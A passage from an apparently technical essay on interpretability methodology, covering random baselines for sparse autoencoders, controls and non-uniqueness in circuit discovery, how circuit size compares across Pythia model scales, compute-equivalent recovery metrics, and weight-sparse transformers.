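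A measure of how many different words activate a feature did distinguish the trained network from the random ones. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained network, but still to only one or a few in the random ones. Heap and colleagues recommend using random baselines and measuring how abstract features are. Loss recovered isn't a useful comparison here because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

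*SAEBench* reports a larger difference on other measures. On Pythia-1B, SAEs from the trained model did significantly better than SAEs from the random one on most supervised measures, including how well individual features identify a concept. But part of this gap comes from the models themselves, since a simple classifier that read the residual stream directly reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The trained model's advantage on auto-interpretability was slight.

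Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. SAE's *decoder* stores the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. In one baseline, these directions started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. The results were close to those of ordinary SAEs:

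| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| auto-interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| identifying a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted SAE is only partly random. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, training can still determine 36% of a direction's squared length, and the rest of the SAE trains normally. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the reconstructed share fell to 0.58, so learning the directions does matter. But the table still gives reason not to treat these scores as proof that the directions match the model's own features.

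### Giving the search a fair control

A common check compares a circuit with random circuits of the same size. Khadka, who calls the risk of gaming "reward hacking", ran this check on seven behaviours that the agent had not trained on, and the random circuits recovered nothing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* makes the check stricter by allowing the random circuits to be larger than the circuit being tested. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports that an IOI circuit with 0.4% of the nodes beat at least 80% of random circuits, even when these contained up to about 60% of the model.

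This check shows that the choice of components matters, but it is weak evidence against gaming. The 30-node circuit for the nonsense task would almost certainly beat 30 random nodes. A fairer control is to run the same search where there is no mechanism to find, such as on a nonsense task or a model with random weights. The size of the resulting circuit shows how much the search can build from unrelated parts. In the replication, a pronoun circuit of 40 nodes would have been poor evidence of a mechanism, since the search needed only about 30 nodes for the nonsense task under the same settings.

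The replication's author worried about this partly because earlier studies had found subnetworks that do well on vision tasks inside networks with random weights. A commenter objected that a search through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will turn up a usable screw, and that this doesn't prove that looking at a screw reveals nothing about its purpose. That is true, but an explanation of a machine also has to show that the machine uses the piece as a screw. Comparing nodes before and after pruning addresses this directly.

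Repeating the search with different random seeds is also useful, though disagreement between runs can mean different things. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model repeats an earlier sequence. They varied how common the words were and ran ACDC three times in each condition. The circuits had different edges but worked on one another's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared across most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it *strong circuit non-uniqueness* when two circuits for a task are both faithful but share few edges.

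In that study, the differences between runs were mostly harmless, whereas in the replication they separated a right rule from a wrong one. Counting shared edges can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to test the circuits on prompts outside the set used for the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the edges that most runs select. They also warn against the common practice of restoring all the outgoing edges of every cited node during scoring. Restoring them raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points because the circuit benefited from edges it didn't cite.

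Researchers can check these tests on models whose mechanism they know. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of them, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit comparison detected the difference. The same comparison found no difference between common and rare words, and this check makes that result more credible.

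SAEs did worse on a test of this kind. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, a few of which were far more common than the rest. Three of four types of SAE reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth reconstructed a similar share of the variance and recovered 43% of the features.

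*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps. The transcoder can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same output. This error could raise Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score, which favours short paths. The replication's author had expected attribution graphs to be more faithful than pruned circuits, because pruning a graph doesn't directly optimise the model's loss. The graphs may still be more faithful, but the toy model shows that gaming can begin before pruning, when the transcoder learns the features that researchers use to build the graph.

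## Comparing models of different sizes

Most of the experiments described so far used small models, while the systems people want to audit are much larger. Interpretability might keep up as models grow if a behaviour takes about 1,000 edges to explain in any model, but it probably won't if that number rises in proportion to the model. Published results seem to support both possibilities, mostly because researchers measure size in different ways.

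### The same circuit in a larger graph

Take a circuit of 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small's graph of 32,491, and compare it with circuits in a graph ten times larger. The last column uses the earlier formula for picking *k* edges out of *N*:

| Edges in the graph | Edges cited | Share cited | Bits to name them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,491 | 1,000 | 3.1% | 6,400 |
| 324,910 | 1,000 | 0.31% | 9,800 |
| 324,910 | 614 | 0.19% | 6,400 |
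| 324,910 | 10,000 | 3.1% | 64,400 |

If the larger model's circuit also has 1,000 edges, its share of the model's edges falls to a tenth of what it was. The number of bits needed to specify the circuit rises by half, because picking each edge from ten times as many takes log<sub>2</sub>(10), or 3.3, more bits. One could therefore report that the explanation stayed the same size, shrank by 90% or grew by 50%, depending on whether one measures edges, share or bits.

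The number of edges cited is closest to the amount that someone has to read. The share of the model's edges cited shows how much of the model the explanation dismisses. This matters to an auditor who wants to skip the rest, but a lower share doesn't make the 1,000 edges easier to understand. A measure in bits also includes the information needed to locate the edges, which grows slowly with the size of the graph, but it leaves out what the edges do.

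Another problem with shares is that the number of edges in a graph doesn't always increase with the size of the model. In the graphs that Bayat Makou and colleagues use for the Pythia models, the number of edges depends on a model's layer and head counts, but not on its width. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B both have 24 layers of 16 heads, so both have 80,581 edges. Pythia-1B has only 16 layers of 8 heads, so it has 10,009 edges, fewer than the much smaller Pythia-160M. Each head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million weights, eight times as many as a head in Pythia-410M.

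### Three studies of circuit size

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, then counted its heads and MLPs. Larger models tended to have larger circuits on all four tasks, with a correlation of 0.9 for continuing a range of years, 0.72 for IOI and for subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for choosing between "he" and "she".

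This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A correlation also doesn't show how fast circuits grow with model size. Tigges and colleagues averaged circuit sizes over all of training, including early stages when the models couldn't yet do the tasks, though they consider circuits from those stages mostly meaningless. Their search also began with a range of 1 edge to 5% of the model's edges. If it stayed within that range, the maximum circuit size was lower for smaller models, which would produce some correlation by itself.

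Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on their copying task to compare common and rare words, but the results also allow a comparison across sizes. The table shows one circuit per model, with edge counts and bits calculated from the shares:

| Model | Edges in the graph | Share kept | Edges kept | Bits to name them | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | 440 | 1,200 | 0.24 |
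| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,400 | 6,100 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,500 | 21,000 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.4% | 940 | 4,500 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,100 | 14,000 | 0.50 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the circuit's share of the model's edges falls by a factor of 13, while the number of edges in the circuit rises almost fivefold and the number of bits almost twelvefold. The divergence doubles, so the largest model's circuit also reproduces its model less accurately. Matching the smallest model's divergence would probably take more edges.

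The edge counts are rough. ACDC removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold, and Bayat Makou and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each model from a list of 11. One step along the list changes a circuit's size by a factor of two to three. Pythia-1.4B's circuit has 40% fewer edges than Pythia-410M's in a graph of the same size, but its threshold was one step higher, which could account for the whole difference. The most useful comparison is between Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, which had the same threshold and both do the task well. The larger model's circuit has about 50% more edges and 1.8 times the divergence, but its share of the model's edges is less than a quarter of the smaller model's.

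Graph size also distorts comparisons of overlap. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search on words of similar frequency, the overlap between two runs (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) averaged 0.80 in Pythia-70M and 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B. Random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.2 and 0.01, so agreement relative to chance is much stronger in the larger model, even though its raw overlap is lower.

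Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found that induction circuits stay small. The test sequences contain random text in which a token A is followed by B, and A appears again at the end, so the model should predict B. Xu counted every head that, at the second A, attends to B at least 50 times as strongly as it would if it spread its attention evenly. Setting all these heads to zero nearly eliminated correct predictions:

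| Model | Induction heads | Heads in the model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | 3 to 6 | 144 | 16.1% | 0.85% |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 384 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE, 1B active of 7B | 4 | 256 | 4.8% | 0% |

In the 124M model, the six ablated heads were three induction heads and three heads that support them. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

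These numbers don't give the size of a complete circuit. Induction also depends on heads that attend to the previous token. The three models with about a billion active parameters have eight or nine strong heads of this kind, and removing these instead of the induction heads also reduced accuracy to 0.3% or less. Xu tested whether the induction heads are necessary but not whether they can do the task alone, and any bottleneck can pass a removal test. The count also depends on the cutoff. In Pythia-1B, lowering the cutoff to 30 times raises the count from 3 heads to 6, and lowering it to 10 times raises the count to 11.

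### Why the results are compatible

If circuits grow more slowly than the graphs that contain them, a larger model's circuit will be bigger but make up a smaller share of its graph. For example, a circuit whose size grew with the square root of the graph's would become ten times larger in a graph with 100 times as many edges, but its share would fall by 90%. Slower growth would fit both the positive correlations of Tigges and colleagues and the falling shares of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Xu's result concerns one kind of head, whose number could stay roughly constant while the rest of the circuit grew. None of the three studies provides a good measure of how fast circuits grow.

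A circuit can also grow without needing a longer description in words. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters solve IOI in much the same three steps as GPT-2 Small, with small differences. For example, the 160M model didn't use one type of head that the others use to detect repetition. If a larger model just has more heads at each step, someone who understands the smaller model already understands most of the larger one, but would still have to check that the extra heads do the same job.

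In a very large graph, a circuit can be a tiny share of the edges and still be a lot to read. The smaller of the circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues extracted from CodeLlama-13B for Boolean expressions has 1,041 edges, or 0.03% of the graph. One of their IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small has about 390 edges, or 1.2% of the graph. The CodeLlama circuit's share is smaller by a factor of more than 40, but it has 2.7 times as many edges, and the number of bits needed to specify it is about 13,800 rather than 3,000. Because the tasks are different, we can infer little from this comparison about how circuits grow with model size. Bhaskar and colleagues examined only a small region of the CodeLlama circuit by hand and left a full interpretation to future work.

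### Recovery and training compute

Recovery percentages are also hard to compare between models of different sizes. As language models improve, each further reduction in loss takes more computation. An explanation that adds 0.1 nats to the loss therefore cancels the gains from much more training computation in a good model than in a poor one, but the recovery percentage is nearly the same for both.

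A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Some of a language model's loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and the remainder is called the *reducible loss*. Suppose the reducible loss *L* falls with training compute *C* as

*L* = *a* × *C*<sup>−0.1</sup>,

where *a* is a constant. Halving the reducible loss then takes 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as much compute. If an explanation raises the loss from *L* to *L* + *d*, the explained version is as good as a model trained with a fraction

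(*L* / (*L* + *d*))<sup>10</sup>

of the original compute. Take two models with reducible losses of 1.0 and 0.5, a baseline of 8 on the same scale, and an explanation that adds 0.1 nats to each:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Reducible loss with the explanation | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Recovery | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Equivalent share of training compute | 39% | 16% |

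The larger model's explanation is very slightly better by recovery but much worse by compute, because the 0.1 nats of loss that each explanation adds is a fifth of the larger model's reducible loss and only a tenth of the smaller model's. To match the smaller model's 39% by compute, the larger model's explanation could add only 0.05 nats, which would be a recovery of 99.3%. The smaller model itself would count as a 93% recovery of the larger one, although it had about a thousandth of the compute.

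Gao and colleagues proposed the compute comparison in 2024 for their GPT-4 autoencoder, which had 98.2% recovery and a compute equivalent of 10%. They also trained autoencoders on a series of smaller models with the same design as GPT-4. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. An autoencoder of fixed size therefore explains larger models less well. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features, compared with the 16 million in the GPT-4 autoencoder.

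Bushnaq and colleagues later used the same measure for VPD, calling it *pretraining compute recovered*. Against a baseline of 8 nats, their best and worst explained versions would have recoveries of 99.8% and 94%. The difference is much easier to see in the compute equivalents, which are 82% and 8%.

The result depends on the curve used to convert loss into compute. Bushnaq and colleagues used the original model's own training curve. One could instead train separate models with different amounts of compute. Training runs usually end by lowering the learning rate, which improves the loss. A model stopped partway hasn't had this improvement, so it tends to be worse than a model whose whole schedule was planned for that amount of compute. Using the training curve therefore tends to match a given loss to more compute, which gives a higher percentage.

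Compute equivalents are better suited to explanations of everything a model does than to circuits for single tasks. In Pythia, the heads that copy the right name in IOI appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens of a 300-billion-token training run, at about the time the models learn the task. Because the models learn it so early, a circuit that did IOI as well as the finished model might have a compute equivalent of only a few percent. For a single behaviour, reporting the loss or the logit difference directly is more informative.

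Even for a whole model, the compute equivalent is based on average loss, so it doesn't show whether an explanation loses a little of every ability or all of a rare one. An auditor may care mostly about the rare ability.

### What to hold fixed

A comparison between a small model and a large one is only informative about scale if little else changes. At least six things need to be the same, or as close as possible:

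- *The behaviour.* A shared name isn't enough. Bayat Makou and colleagues and Xu both study copying from earlier text, but the former repeat five tokens as a cue and the latter repeats one. The behaviour must also be one that the small model has, which rules out most of what makes large models interesting. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, may well show different trends.
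- *Competence.* Pythia-410M is right at least 92.9% of the time with the five-token cue and 3.7% of the time with the one-token cue. On the five-token task, Pythia-70M manages only 30% to 67%, depending on how common the words are. A small circuit in a model that mostly fails may just reflect how little there is to explain. Low accuracy doesn't always mean that the mechanism is missing, however. In one of Xu's control experiments, removing a random set of heads raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 4% to 36%.
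- *The unit.* Three heads in Pythia-1B contain more weights than eleven in Pythia-410M. Counting heads favours models with a few large ones.
- *The ablation.* Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with activations from altered prompts. When they set the uncited activations to zero instead, circuits in the largest models fell to near-chance accuracy. A different ablation could therefore change the apparent effect of scale as well as the individual scores.
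- *The target.* The circuits should reach the same absolute loss or the same divergence from their models. It is safer to repeat the comparison at several targets, since two recovery curves can cross.
- *Search effort.* A weak search returns a larger circuit than necessary, and the same search may be weaker in a larger graph.

Search effort is probably the hardest of these to equalise. Bhaskar and colleagues took about five hours to run ACDC on GPT-2 Small with 200 examples. ACDC tests edges one at a time, and CodeLlama-13B has 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small and more than 100 times as many parameters. If the time per test grew in proportion to the parameters, the same search on CodeLlama-13B would take about seven years on one processor. Bhaskar and colleagues used their own method for CodeLlama-13B, on 32 processors.

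Faster search methods make it practical to study large models, but the quality of their results can fall with scale. In the larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's had only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's had 79% to 99%. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG, so some of the growth they measured may come from the search including more unnecessary edges in larger graphs. This is only a possibility, because their tasks were different and may have suited EAP-IG better. Running two search methods on every model would help settle the question.

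### Scaling weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues' study of weight-sparse transformers meets more of these conditions than the other studies. They use the same 20 Python tasks, small nodes, ablation and target loss for every model. They vary model size by widening the layers while keeping the number of layers constant. They can also choose how many weights are nonzero, so they can change that number and the total number of weights separately.

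Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed total size makes its circuits smaller but its general predictions worse. Increasing the total size by widening the model, while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, lowers its loss on general Python code and reduces the number of edges in its circuits for the 20 tasks.

A larger model can do more with the same number of nonzero weights because it has more places to put them. Stating which weights are nonzero takes a number of bits roughly proportional to the number of nonzero weights times the logarithm of the total number of weights. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, this takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight. If the model has ten times as many weights in total and the same number are nonzero, it takes about 15. Training can use this extra freedom to store information in the pattern of connections.

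The wider model also has fewer nonzero weights per neuron and per residual channel, so a circuit with a given number of nodes tends to have fewer edges. Some of the improvement therefore follows directly from the model's design. It is still useful, because a person has fewer connections to trace for each component.

The wider model has no more nonzero weights than the narrower one, but it is larger when measured in bits. The 20 tasks are simple, and the average size of their circuits doesn't account for whatever gives the wider model its lower loss on other code. So even though these tasks get easier to explain as the model widens, the entire model may not.

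Nobody knows how far the trend continues. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of this inefficiency comes from neurons that stop responding during training, and better methods might reduce it. But Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they don't expect to build or fully explain a frontier model this way.

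They suggest two ways to learn about large dense models anyway. One is to train a series of sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for patterns that dense models share. There is a little evidence that this could work, since dense models of similar ability to the sparse model also made mistakes on the long nested lists that it got wrong.

The other approach is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations at each layer. Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar change, intended to make the model end a line with a colon instead of starting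 a new one, had a weaker effect. For a frontier model, they propose building bridges only for a narrow and important set of prompts, such as those involving deception. This would save compute, but the explanation would cover only those prompts.

Even if the compute problem were solved, Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviours in capable models to be extremely large, because each node is so small. They also say capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Measurements on simple tasks like closing a quotation would not reveal this, because the circuits for those tasks could keep shrinking while the explanations of harder behaviours grew.
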